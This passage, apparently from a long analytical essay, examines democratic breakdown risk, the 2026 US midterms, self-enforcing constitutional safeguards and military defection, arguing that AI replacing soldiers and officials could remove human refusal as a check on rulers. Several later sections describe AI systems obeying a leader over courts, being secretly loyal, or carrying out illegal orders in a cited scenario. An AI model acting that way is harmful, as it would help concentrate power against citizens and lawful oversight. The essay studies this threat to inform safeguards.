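In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) used one statistical model to estimate each democracy's yearly risk of breakdown from its income, growth, years as a democracy, earlier breakdowns, neighbours and previous democracy score. Higher scores went with lower risk on most of the measures he used. His results also suggest that experience of democracy may protect against takeovers by incumbents as well as coups, though many of these results were not statistically significant.

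To test the model, Treisman estimated it on data up to 2017 and used it to rank the democracies most at risk in 2019 and 2020. V-Dem recorded seven electoral democracies as failing in those years, and four were among his 20 most endangered. Four liberal democracies lost that higher status, and all four were on his list of the 20 most endangered liberal democracies. The test for liberal democracies was fairly easy, because 20 countries are a large share of the world's total.

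In a harder test, Treisman used only income and the state's administrative capacity, with data up to 1999, to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. On the Polity index, an older measure of democracy, the model predicted 22 failures, and 22 occurred. On the V-Dem index, it predicted 19, but 40 occurred. When Treisman added growth, past breakdowns, years of democracy and the V-Dem score itself, the V-Dem prediction rose to 46.

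Treisman found less evidence that politicians' norms keep democracies alive. The best study he found, by Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán, linked democratic breakdowns in Latin America to powerful groups and leaders who opposed democracy. The link disappeared when he left out Argentina and Uruguay, where the armed forces had favoured dictatorship before each of the five breakdowns. Soldiers' attitudes may matter more than politicians', but two countries are far too few to establish this.

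### A yearly probability for an old, rich democracy

Treisman's model, based on data up to about 2020, gives these yearly risks for the United States. The ten-year figures assume the yearly risk stays constant.

| What counts as breakdown | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Polity no longer rates the country a democracy | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| V-Dem no longer rates it a democracy | 0.07% | 0.7% |
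| Freedom House no longer rates it "free" | 0.6% | 5.8% |

The middle figure, about 1 in 1,400 a year, is the most useful here because it comes from the same project as the Liberal Democracy Index. It is so low because the United States is richer and older than any democracy that has failed. Excluding foreign occupation, Treisman found no breakdown at an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years of democracy. American income per person was $55,000 in 2018. *Why Democracies Survive*, which uses a century of evidence up to 2019, concludes that rich democracies have faced less danger than many commentators suggest.

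Democracies can face some risk of breakdown even at incomes where none has failed. Suppose that democracies had spent 1,000 country-years (an invented figure) above $26,000 a head without a failure. If the true risk were 0.3 per cent a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures, so the record could not rule out that risk. Estimates for the United States also extrapolate from poorer countries to incomes at which no democracy has ever broken down.

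Polity's coders decided that the United States had stopped being a democracy in 2020. Treisman thinks they broke their own rules, and he may well be right. But if the coders were right, an event with odds of about 1 in 2,500 under his model happened within two years.

The American score has also fallen since he made these estimates. In the V-Dem version of his model, a drop of 0.1 in the electoral score multiplies the yearly risk by about 3.6. The fall in the Liberal Democracy Index in 2025 implies an electoral drop of roughly that size. Applying this multiplier to the middle figure gives a risk of about 0.25 per cent a year, or 2.5 per cent over ten years. That is still low, but the model does not account for whether a president is trying to concentrate power.

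### When decline has already begun

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) divides survival into two stages. A democracy can avoid serious decline or, failing that, stop the decline before breakdown. The paper counts a decline as serious if a country's V-Dem electoral score fell by at least 0.10 over the whole episode. Breakdown meant becoming an autocracy, usually one that still held elections.

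Between 1900 and 2019, democracies spent 4,374 country-years outside any such decline and entered one 96 times, a rate of 2.2 per cent a year. By the end of 2019, 84 of these declines had finished, 65 of them in autocracy and 19 short of breakdown. Multiplying the yearly rate by the share that ended in autocracy gives the average democracy a risk of about 1.7 per cent a year of starting a decline that ends in breakdown, roughly 24 times Treisman's original figure for the United States.

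Democracies already in decline break down at a much higher rate. By the end of 2019, counting the 12 declines still under way, democracies had spent 451 country-years in decline and had broken down in 65 of them, a rate of about 14 per cent a year. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of a later V-Dem brief, reports that even fewer survive, with only 11 per cent of cases avoiding breakdown between 1900 and 2023.

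Boese and colleagues also found that countries with strong courts and long experience of democracy were more likely both to avoid a decline and to survive one. Richer countries were more likely to avoid a decline, though the statistical evidence for this was weak, and income made no clear difference once a decline had started. Strong legislatures made no clear difference at either stage. These findings don't prove that strong courts help democracies survive, and the court scores come from experts who may already have seen a country's troubles coming. Still, they are mildly encouraging for the United States, where the courts' score held up much better in 2025 than Congress's.

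So the risk for a country like the United States in 2025 was either about 0.25 per cent or about 14 per cent a year, depending on which countries it is compared with. The higher figure comes from all kinds of democracies, many of them young and some overthrown by coups, so it is probably much too high for a country with two centuries of elections. The lower figure probably understates the danger from a government that had already weakened several checks. The American record since 2016 fits neither group neatly. Boese and colleagues date the start of a serious decline to that year. But a V-Dem brief published in January 2025, just before a steeper decline began, named the United States among the countries that had avoided breakdown.

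### Countries that recover

Breakdown is often temporary. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies 98 declines since 1900, in 65 countries, that were soon followed by recovery. These make up almost half of all declines, and 70 per cent of those in the last 30 years. Nearly all the recoveries brought countries back to at least their earlier level of democracy.

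But these numbers include countries that were autocracies throughout and only became less harsh. Of the 44 turnarounds that began in a democracy, 39 involved a breakdown into autocracy before the recovery. In those cases, courts and legislatures had already failed to prevent autocracy, and recovery came through elections, protests, splits among the powerful or a ruler's mistakes.

When NPR asked Seema Shah of International IDEA about Poland and Hungary, she said in the WYSO report that 90 per cent of countries that recover from a democratic decline suffer another within five years. She did not say whose research this was, but the figure and the five-year limit match those in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025). Cheeseman gives the same 90 per cent in Spokane Public Radio's *After backsliding democracy often comes back weaker and more fragile* (2026).

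The article starts from V-Dem's list of turnarounds and keeps only countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. It counts a recovery as lasting if the electoral score did not fall by more than 0.05 over the next five years. Of 21 recoveries since 1994, five had finished too recently to judge and 14 failed. Only those in Mali and Malawi met this test, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The failure rate among the 16 recoveries that could be judged is 88 per cent, which fits the article's "nearly 90 percent", although some of its other percentages do not match its counts.

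Shah's version is broader than this evidence supports. The evidence covers only sixteen cases. A fall of 0.05 is half the minimum decline that V-Dem counts as serious, so a country could fail the test and remain a democracy. All of these countries had also lost their democracy completely before regaining it. By V-Dem's count, Poland and the United States had not, so the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence about either country.

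Poland shows why recovery is hard. After the Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it took control of public broadcasting and packed the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists, refusing to recognise judges whom the previous government had appointed. It lost power in 2023, but the Tribunal then obstructed the new government's media reforms, and President Duda, a Law and Justice ally, vetoed other changes. In 2025 another candidate backed by the party won the presidency. According to Bianchi and colleagues, removing loyalists lawfully takes years, but breaking the rules to remove them quickly would weaken the rule of law that the new government had promised to restore.

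Hungary's recovery is much newer. Hungary is the richest country in Treisman's data to have suffered a breakdown, which V-Dem and Freedom House both date to 2018, yet voters removed its government in 2026. In Langfitt's NPR report, *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, Lorinc Redei, a Hungarian-born professor at the University of Texas, attributes the defeat to falling living standards, inflation and bad hospitals. No one can apply the five-year test until 2031.

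Hungary's voters could still vote out their government after V-Dem stopped considering it democratic. So a democracy can break down, and not just backslide, without its government coming close to having power that no one else can check.

### The midterms as a test of forecasts

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Political scientists had disagreed about what would happen. Most of the experts in Bright Line Watch's pre-election survey expected prominent Republicans to deny that the results were legitimate. In October, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way had gone further, according to the political scientist Michael McFaul, and judged that the United States was already a competitive authoritarian regime, in which the opposition can still contest elections but the government abuses its power to tilt them heavily in its favour.

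Frances Lee, a political scientist who studies Congress, predicted in September that the vote would follow the normal pattern of American midterms. She expected Republicans to lose seats even where they had redrawn districts to protect themselves, and she expected most losing candidates to concede. She called this "falsifiable optimism", and in *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026) she says she was too cautious.

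*The 2026 US Midterms* (Kenworthy, 2026) reports that Democrats won about 57 per cent of House seats and 55 per cent of the Senate. Turnout was around 49 per cent, very high for a midterm. President Trump had said he would accept only "honest" results, but after the vote he accepted them and congratulated the Democrats. In North Carolina, Republican legislators had drawn a map intended to give them 11 of the 14 House seats. Days after the vote, Democrats looked likely to take 10 of the 14, because the map had spread Republican voters too thinly to withstand a large swing.

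The administration had tried to influence how the election was run. Kenworthy lists attempts to prevent early voting, block certain voters, prosecute election workers and throw out results, and says courts ruled against the administration in all 30 cases. Many of the judges were Republican appointees. McFaul adds that the Supreme Court refused an emergency request to set aside 20,000 ballots in California. Levitsky told NPR that the administration had also tried to centralise voter lists and restrict postal voting, and that none of it worked.

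White House spokeswoman Lauren Biss called Langfitt's report "completely ridiculous" and said that Trump had done more than any other president to ensure free and fair elections.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 adults, and 83 per cent of those who had voted said the election was well run, as did 63 per cent of those who had backed Republican candidates for the House. Only 44 per cent of Republican voters were confident that officials had counted postal votes accurately, about the same share as after the 2022 midterms.

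Lee's forecast was the most accurate and the closest to the historical average, since the president's party has lost seats in all but two midterms from 1938 on. Bright Line Watch's experts were wrong about Republican leaders, at least in the first days after the vote. This is a reason to discount expert pessimism a little, but it doesn't show that the same kind of experts were wrong to lower their ratings of Congress in 2025. Levitsky and Way's verdict is harder to score because it described the regime rather than predicting this result, and governments in competitive authoritarian regimes can lose elections, as Hungary's did. McFaul takes the result as overwhelming evidence that the United States is still a democracy. Levitsky expects Trump to keep trying, but with less success now that he is weaker and Democrats control Congress.

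A peaceful, accepted result after a landslide is weak evidence that electoral institutions are strong, because a heavy defeat is hard to deny even where institutions are weak. In an example with invented probabilities, someone thinks American electoral institutions are equally likely to be strong or weak. If strong institutions would produce such a result after a landslide 95 per cent of the time and weak ones 60 per cent, seeing it should raise this person's confidence in strong institutions from 50 per cent to about 61 per cent. After a very close election, the chances might be 90 and 20 per cent, and the same peaceful outcome would raise that confidence to about 82 per cent.

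Both optimists and pessimists recognised this. Brendan Nyhan, who co-directs Bright Line Watch, said the result was hard to deny because it was so clear, and used the phrase "too big to rig". Lee said the closest races, still undecided when she spoke, would be a tougher test of whether losers concede. McFaul noted that the Democrats' margin had made a planned challenge to the Alaska Senate result irrelevant. Nyhan also thought voters were punishing Trump much more for the economy and the war in Iran than for attacking democracy, so a popular president who did the same things might not face such a defeat.

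The checks that worked in November also depended on people. Lawyers brought the cases, judges decided them, and state and local officials ran polling stations and counted votes. Several state governments had signalled that they would resist any attempt to intimidate voters. The election is good evidence that enough of these people were still willing to do their jobs in 2026, but it cannot show what would happen if AI did those jobs.

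## Safeguards that depend on people's cooperation and safeguards that do not

A president who loses a court case or an election usually obeys, although he commands an army and the judges and vote counters do not. The constitution requires him to obey, but he could try to ignore it. Levinson (2011), writing in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that pointing to the courts, the separation of powers or the states does not explain his obedience, because it leaves open why a leader willing to break a constitutional rule would respect the institution that is supposed to enforce it.

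Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that democracy is stable only if officials are better off respecting its limits on their power. He calls such limits self-enforcing and uses a game-theoretic model to show when they hold.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

The players are a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can respect both groups' rights or abuse one group, for instance by seizing its property. The groups then decide simultaneously whether to resist. The ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power, so he falls only if both resist.

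The payoffs used here are invented to fit that structure. Staying in office is worth 10 to the ruler, and each group starts with 10. An abuse takes 4 from its victims, but the ruler gains only 2 because the rest is wasted. Resisting costs a group 1, whether or not it works. If the ruler respects everyone, all three players end with 10. If he abuses group A, the outcomes are:

| Who resists | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
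|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Only A | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Only B | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Group B has lost nothing and would only lose 1 by resisting, so if the players meet just once, it stays out. A knows it would be resisting alone, so it gives in, and the ruler takes his 12.

The result can change if the groups expect to meet repeatedly. Suppose each group helps the other only as long as the other has always done the same. If B stands aside now, the ruler will be free to abuse someone in every later round. B will be the victim half the time and will lose an average of 2 a round. Giving up 1 now to prevent that is worthwhile for B as long as it values the next round at least a third as much as this one. A ruler who expects both groups to resist would get 0 from abusing either one and 10 from leaving them alone, so he leaves them alone even if he has no respect for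 their rights.

However, a much worse outcome is also stable. If each group expects the other to stay at home, both do, and the abuse never stops. A ruler can encourage this by sharing the proceeds. If he always abuses A and gives B half his gain, B ends every round with 11 and has no reason to help A, however far ahead it looks. Weingast describes policing rights as a coordination problem among citizens, with asymmetries that they find hard to resolve without some central authority.

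A constitution can help by settling in advance what counts as an abuse. Weingast applies his argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when politicians from both main factions turned against James II. Parliament then drew up a Declaration of Rights listing things that no monarch could lawfully do, so later generations had an agreed point at which to resist.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend this into a general account of law. In their model, ordinary people enforce the law by withdrawing cooperation from lawbreakers or damaging their reputations. People will act together in this way only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment, so the law has to be stable, open, universal and clear. On this view, the rule of law is a pattern of behaviour that lasts because people expect one another to keep to it, and it does not reside in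 any particular court or belief.

The same reasoning applies inside the state. Dragu and Polborn study the administrators whom a government asks to carry out abuses. An official who refuses alone may lose her job and achieve little, but the policy may be stopped if officials refuse together. If officials know the human rights laws and know that their colleagues do too, each can better predict what the others will do. Publicising these laws can therefore change a government's behaviour even if the government is indifferent to them.

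### Why losers accept defeat

In Weingast's account, the ruler obeys because he fears his subjects. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski considered parties that have just lost an election, which can also hope to win a later one. A party accepts defeat if that prospect is worth more than what it could expect from fighting the result. Hadfield and Weingast group both accounts among theories that treat a constitution as a self-enforcing pact between people with different interests.

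In an example with invented numbers, a term in office is worth 10 to a defeated president's party, which has a 40 per cent chance of winning the next election, so waiting is worth 4. Seizing power for good would be worth 50, but an attempt has only a 15 per cent chance of success and brings losses of 5 whether or not it succeeds. An attempt is therefore worth 2.5, and the party accepts defeat. If AI doubled the chance of success to 30 per cent, an attempt would be worth 10, and the party would do better to try to seize power even though its chance of winning the next election had not changed.

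Whether a party tries to seize power depends on how much is at stake as well as on its chance of success. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, ask why the US Constitution has lasted more than two centuries when most national constitutions last less than two decades. They argue that a stable constitution must, among other things, lower the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and powerful elites. Their main example is the takings clause, which makes the government pay for private property it takes, so property owners have less to fear from losing an election. AI that could make one party's rule permanent would raise the stakes for everyone. Even a party with no wish to rule forever might then cheat for fear that its opponents would cheat first.

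Citizens who would resist a stolen election still need to know that others will join them. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2011) points out that people judge a government from different evidence, such as their own wages or the local hospital, so they find it hard to coordinate a credible threat of protest. In Fearon's 2006 draft of the paper, citizens can rebel at any time but unseat the ruler only if enough of them do so. A fixed electoral calendar helps because everyone sees the same breach at the same time if the ruler suspends a scheduled election or blatantly rigs it.

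Subtle rigging gives no such signal. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* presents evidence that reputable foreign observers can supply one. Protests after elections were more likely and lasted longer when international observers had issued a negative report. The reports may not have caused all of the difference, since the worst frauds would probably have provoked the most protest anyway. Honest reports can also discredit protests by losers who falsely claim fraud.

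### When the ruler needs neither group

Suppose AI systems that obey the ruler in Weingast's game do the work of his soldiers, police and officials, so he no longer needs either group's support. The other assumptions stay the same. If he abuses A and both groups resist, he keeps his office and his payoff of 12, while A ends with 5 and B with 9.

A would have done better to give in and keep 6. B gains nothing by helping, now or in any later round, because its help no longer protects anyone. Neither group has a reason to resist, however much it cares about the future. The ruler doesn't have to choose between them, since abusing both brings him 14. Only his own goodwill could restrain him, even if the constitution is as clear as it was before and both groups agree completely that he has broken it.

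Marletta's *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown* describes a similar change in incentives. Political actors abandon a constitution, as they might a contract, when complying no longer serves their interests. This happens when enforcement or its legitimacy collapses. AI could remove the enforcement even if the constitution's text stayed the same.

In practice, automation would come in stages. As AI does more of the work of an army or administration with no person able to refuse, united resistance might still unseat the ruler, but less reliably. If r is the probability that it would, a ruler who expects both groups to resist can expect 12 × (1 − r) from an abuse. That is less than the 10 he gets from behaving well if r is above about 17 per cent. Group A, if it considers only the current round, gains from joint resistance when r is above 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, then, the ruler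 would still be deterred if he expected joint resistance, but he could guess that A would not think it worthwhile to resist.

With other payoffs, the ruler might stop being afraid before his victims stopped resisting. In either case, his restraint gives way at a threshold rather than weakening in step with the automated share. He may behave perfectly while r falls from 90 per cent to 30, and quite differently at 15. His good behaviour before then would reveal little about how close he was to the threshold.

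The ruler still needs people until the automation is finished. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) notes that leaders are tempted to deny past supporters the rewards they are owed. Leaders often pay anyway because they will need supporters again. A leader who will soon need nobody can't make a promise of future rewards believable, and Forethought warns that AI could replace even the loyal supporters of a successful coup. Generals and ministers who understood this would have a selfish reason to refuse to cooperate while their refusal still mattered. But they would have to recognise the danger in time and trust one another to act, which is Weingast's coordination problem.

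### Who has to act

In these theories, a limit is usually self-enforcing because of the threat that people will stop cooperating. Citizens might withdraw their support, officials might refuse to carry out orders, or crowds might make a country ungovernable.

A cooperation-dependent safeguard works because the people needed to carry out an order can refuse, delay or expose it. A self-enforcing safeguard is one that leaders obey even without goodwill, because defying it would leave them worse off. Many safeguards fit both definitions today, but they might fit neither if a leader no longer needed the people who uphold them.

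| Safeguard | Who has to act | If the leader does not need them | What could still bind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders | Officials who must stop or reverse the conduct | AI systems carry on after the ruling | Systems built to obey courts; banks and other outsiders who treat the act as void |
| Impeachment | Legislators, then everyone who must stop obeying the removed leader | The leader loses the title but keeps control of the systems | Control that passes automatically to the lawful successor |
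| Elections | Voters, election staff, and people ready to resist a stolen result | The leader loses the count and stays | Authority over AI systems that expires on a fixed date |
| Free press | Insiders who talk, reporters, and readers able to act | Fewer insiders know, and readers have little leverage | Records that the leader cannot alter; reactions abroad |
| Federalism | State governors, police, judges and election officials | Federal AI does the work without the states' help | The states' own money, police and computing |
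| Strikes | Workers | Output continues | Very little, except in jobs that AI cannot do |
| Taxation | Taxpayers and lenders | Revenue comes from a few automated firms | The owners of those firms; foreign lenders |
| The army | Soldiers and officers | Machines carry out the order | Separate forces under other commanders; foreign armies |
| The civil service | Officials who process, record and approve | Software does the paperwork for any order | Agencies with their own systems and legal duties |

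A court order to release a prisoner works because a jailer opens the door. If software ran the prison and took instructions only from the president, the order would have no effect there. Court rulings might still constrain the president through people outside the prison. For example, a bank could refuse to pay out money that a court had frozen, and a buyer could refuse property that a court had ruled the government didn't own. These outsiders remain a check only while the president needs something they have.

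Impeachment depends on people's obedience to take effect. In the United States, a majority of the House of Representatives can charge a president, and two-thirds of the senators present can convict and remove him. Congress can hold these votes without the executive branch's help, but removal takes effect in practice because guards, generals and clerks start obeying the vice-president instead. AI systems would do the same only if someone had designed them to and the outgoing president had been unable to change the design.

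Elections have a similar weak point at the handover of power. Even if the whole federal government were automated, state officials could still count the votes honestly. Through Fearon's public signal, every citizen would still know that the president had lost and was refusing to leave. The signal works by helping people act together, so its value depends on whether acting together could still remove him.

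A free press has to find out what the government is doing and tell people who can do something about it. Automation threatens both, because an order that passes through five people gives reporters fewer potential sources than one that passes through five thousand, and readers who can no longer strike or refuse orders are less able to act on what they learn. Detailed logs kept by AI systems may partly make up for the lost sources. An investigator with access to complete logs could learn more than any leaker could tell her, but a leader who controlled the logs would presumably delete them.

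Federalism is one of the stronger checks because American states have their own revenue, courts and police. Weingast argues in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that federalism played a critical role in protecting markets from the state in both England and the United States. However, some of the states' influence over the federal government comes from its need for their staff. A president with enough AI investigators and analysts would need fewer local police to enforce his policies. The states would keep any influence that came from owning things he wanted or from having forces he could not easily defeat.

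Strikes would lose their force in some jobs sooner than in others. A few hundred irreplaceable technicians at a power station might have great leverage for years after office workers had lost theirs. The influence that comes from paying taxes would probably shift to different people. Rulers who need money from millions of people have a reason to listen to them, though this reason is weaker in oil states. If a handful of AI companies paid most of the tax, the government would have to bargain with their owners instead.

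Nearly every safeguard in the table depends on the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, so the nine are much less independent of one another than they appear. If each had a 50 per cent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all nine failing together would be about 0.2 per cent. If all nine depended on the same soldiers and officials, that chance could be close to 50 per cent, and a forecaster who assumed independence could underestimate it by a factor of more than 200.

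### Rival powers and better-informed citizens

Every safeguard depends at least partly on people's cooperation. Even a lock that needs two keys depends on the people who hold the keys and on whoever could replace the lock. Safeguards can usefully be compared by how many people's cooperation a leader needs, how easily he could replace those people, and whether they have power that does not come from working for him.

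Some checks depend on rivals who have their own force or money. Hadfield and Weingast cite work by Greif and others on how coalitions of medieval merchants secured protection for themselves and their goods from foreign kings, even though the merchants had no vote and no court that could bind those kings. A king who wanted trade had to consider whether the merchants would take it elsewhere. This gave them bargaining power that did not depend on the loyalty of the king's own soldiers and clerks. A state government, a foreign supplier of chips or a company with its own data centres could have similar power over a president whose administration was fully automated.

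These rivals are a less democratic check than ten thousand soldiers and officials. A few owners can coordinate more easily than millions of citizens, but a leader can also buy them off more easily, as the ruler in the game does when he shares his gains with group B. They may protect their own property without defending anyone else's rights. The leader might also seize what they own if his automated forces were much stronger than theirs.

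Another objection to the theory is that people obey the law for reasons other than fear. Hadfield and Weingast review research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others that found people are more likely to comply with rules they believe treat them fairly. Leaders may also have convictions about obeying the law, and automation would not remove them. But when a leader needs the cooperation of thousands of people, their convictions restrain him too. If he needs only machines, whether he obeys the law may depend on his character alone.

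AI could also help people monitor the government. A small legislative staff could use it to read every contract an agency signs, compare spending with the law and notice when a department stops answering judges. Citizens could use it to check returns from thousands of polling places on election night. In Weingast's game, this would make abuses obvious to both groups and make it harder for B to pretend that nothing had happened. Evidence on foreign election observers suggests that credible information about fraud helps people act together. It is uncertain whether people would trust an AI system's findings as much as those of a reputable observer mission, especially if the government had its own AI system that reached the opposite conclusion.

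The same technology could help the government find organisers before a protest begins. In the game, that raises the cost of resisting. At a cost of 1, group A gains by resisting alongside B, but at any cost above 4 it would rather submit to the abuse, even if united resistance were certain to succeed. Cheap surveillance could therefore protect a ruler who still depended on human soldiers. Tools that let people communicate safely would lower the cost of resisting.

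So AI may change how clearly people see an abuse, how much they lose by resisting, and whether resistance would work if everyone joined in. Better information helps citizens see abuses and perhaps lowers what they lose by resisting, but it cannot make up for resistance no longer working. In the version of the game where the ruler needs nobody, both groups already know exactly what he has done, so more information would not help them stop him.

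Three kinds of design could partly replace human refusal. The first is divided control, so that a dangerous order needs approval from people who do not answer to the same leader. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The second is buying military systems from several suppliers. This limits the danger if one company's systems are secretly loyal to someone, but it does not restrain a president whom every system obeys. The third is AI that refuses unlawful orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, and the robots carry out some illegal orders as a result. A refusal rule would have to settle that priority in advance, and somebody would have to decide what counted as unlawful when lawyers disagree. All three designs also need protection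 from the leader they are meant to restrain. Forethought argues that even a powerful leader could not remove some such measures alone, such as contract terms that a supplier enforces through the technology itself. That protection would last only as long as the leader could not replace the supplier or force it to give way.

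## When soldiers refuse orders, and what automation would change

Soldiers ordered to close a parliament or fire on a crowd usually have little time and poor information. They may think the order is wrong, but they can face prison or execution if they end up on the losing side. Past coups and crackdowns are the best evidence of how much protection human soldiers provide, and so of how much a country would lose if machines replaced them.

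### Guessing which side will win

Singh's *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player wants to end up doing what the others do. The book draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. It is the basis for Davidson's view that a small automated force might be enough for a coup.

In an example with invented numbers, two brigade commanders must each choose a side. Each gets 10 if both back the government, 7 if both back the plotters and 0 if they split and have to fight each other. If one commander thinks the other will join the coup with probability p, joining is worth 7p to him on average and staying loyal is worth 10 × (1 − p). He therefore does better to join once p is above about 59 per cent, even though both commanders prefer the government.

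Plotters therefore try to raise p. A review of the book in Australian Outlook explains that they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup, which Singh calls "making a fact". The bluff can work because people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup has a chance, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Popularity and brute force matter less. Singh also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, as did Albrecht and colleagues, whose data run to 2017. Presumably a general can telephone other commanders and sound as though he is already in charge, without having to capture something first as a captain would.

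Anderson (2016) notes that Singh's main example is Ghana, where officers had seen many coups. If officers in an old democracy, who have seen none, think there is a 1 per cent chance that a colleague would join a coup, a false broadcast has to raise that estimate much further than it would for officers who start at 40 per cent. According to Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh thinks coups are unlikely in many countries but warns against assuming that one could never happen there.

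### How often coups happen and succeed

The first version of Powell and Thyne's list contained 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, only 12 of them in Europe. In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, Zhu (2024) matched an updated list of 491 attempts with data on types of government. Dividing the number of attempts under each type of government by its number of country-years gives a rate for that type.

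| Type of government | Country-years | Attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 5,303 | 122 | 2.3 | 51.6% |
| Monarchy | 1,056 | 25 | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Rule by a dominant party | 2,569 | 82 | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Rule by one leader | 1,477 | 113 | 7.7 | 44.2% |
| Military rule | 638 | 110 | 17.2 | 48.2% |
| All, including other types | 11,365 | 491 | 4.3 | 49.9% |

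Democracies face fewer coup attempts than most other governments, but those attempts succeed about as often as they do elsewhere. Zhu's explanation is that plotters act only when they think they have at least an even chance of success. The 50 per cent threshold assumes that plotters would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, which is convenient but hard to check. Plotters also misjudge their chances, as in Venezuela, where all 13 attempts failed.

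*Coup d'État and Democracy* finds that democracies face about as many coup attempts as non-democracies run by civilians, and that plots against democracies are nearly twice as likely to succeed. It argues that legal limits stop democratic leaders from repressing rivals, which gives those rivals less reason to plot but leaves the government more exposed if they do. Zhu's raw counts show neither pattern, perhaps because they don't adjust for other differences between countries, such as wealth. But neither set of figures shows that democracies are better at defeating a coup once it has begun. Any advantage they have comes from fewer attempts being made. AI that made a hopeless plot look promising would directly weaken that advantage, and this risk would not show up in past success rates.

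The data also miss the earliest refusals. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. This means they don't count a plot that ends when a general refuses to join. They also include attempts begun by civilians inside the government, since the army often decides the outcome later. In 1962, for example, an attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

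### A guard strong enough to be dangerous

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove her. The usual conclusion is that rulers who face serious enemies must build strong armies and so run a higher risk of a coup. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that this overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power also inherits the enemy.

In their model, a general of competence θ with military resources m defeats an opponent of strength x with probability θm / (θm + x). The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. The outside threat, which may be foreign or domestic, has strength T. A loyal general who defeats the threat keeps a benefit b, which is less than the 1 he would get from ruling. A coup costs him c, and he has to beat the ruler's defences and then the threat. If D is his chance of beating the defences and P his chance of beating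 the threat, he does better to rebel when:

P × (D − b) > c

Suppose that θ is 1, m is 4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1. With these invented numbers, D is 0.8. If the threat's strength is 1, P is also 0.8, the left side is 0.24, and the general rebels. If the threat's strength is 16, P falls to 0.2 and the left side to 0.06. He then stays loyal, because power is worth little to him if the enemy will probably take it away.

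The danger comes when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler may expect a threat 16 times larger than the real one and pay for an army to match, while her general knows the true size. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than the threats themselves, makes armies disloyal. They cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and international crises.

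Rulers also protect themselves by keeping presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command. Erica De Bruin, whose research is the subject of Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this. In a democracy, however, a guard that answers only to the president could help him carry out a self-coup.

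### Refusing to fire on a crowd

Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can bring down a ruler without staging a coup, by failing to put down an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have less reason to save the ruler.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares more than 300 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, roughly twice the rate for violent ones. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed if soldiers or police defected. Critics say the data may miss small protests that governments crushed early, and that many campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots.

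Another weakness of the finding about defections is that soldiers may desert a government because it is already losing. In an invented example, half of governments are weak and fall to 80 per cent of protest campaigns, while the other half are strong and fall to 20 per cent. Soldiers defect from 70 per cent of the weak governments and 10 per cent of the strong ones, but their defection has no effect on the result. Campaigns with defections would still succeed about 73 per cent of the time, and those without only 35 per cent. The real effect of defection is surely greater than zero, but the difference in success rates does not by itself show how large it is.

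### Algiers, Leipzig, Brasília and Beijing

The timing of a refusal is easier to see in individual cases. In April 1961 a group of retired French generals used paratroopers to seize Algiers, hoping to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on radio and television and forbade soldiers to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, and many stopped cooperating. Pilots flew transport aircraft out of the plotters' reach, and commanders who had been waiting to see what happened sided with Paris. The coup collapsed within days. Refusal took effect after the coup had begun, mostly among people well below the generals. De Gaulle's broadcast helped because those who heard it knew that others had heard the same order.

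On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people in Leipzig marched against the East German government past thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the ruling party in the district, asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and let the march pass. Because he did not start a crackdown, the men facing the crowd never had to refuse an order to shoot.

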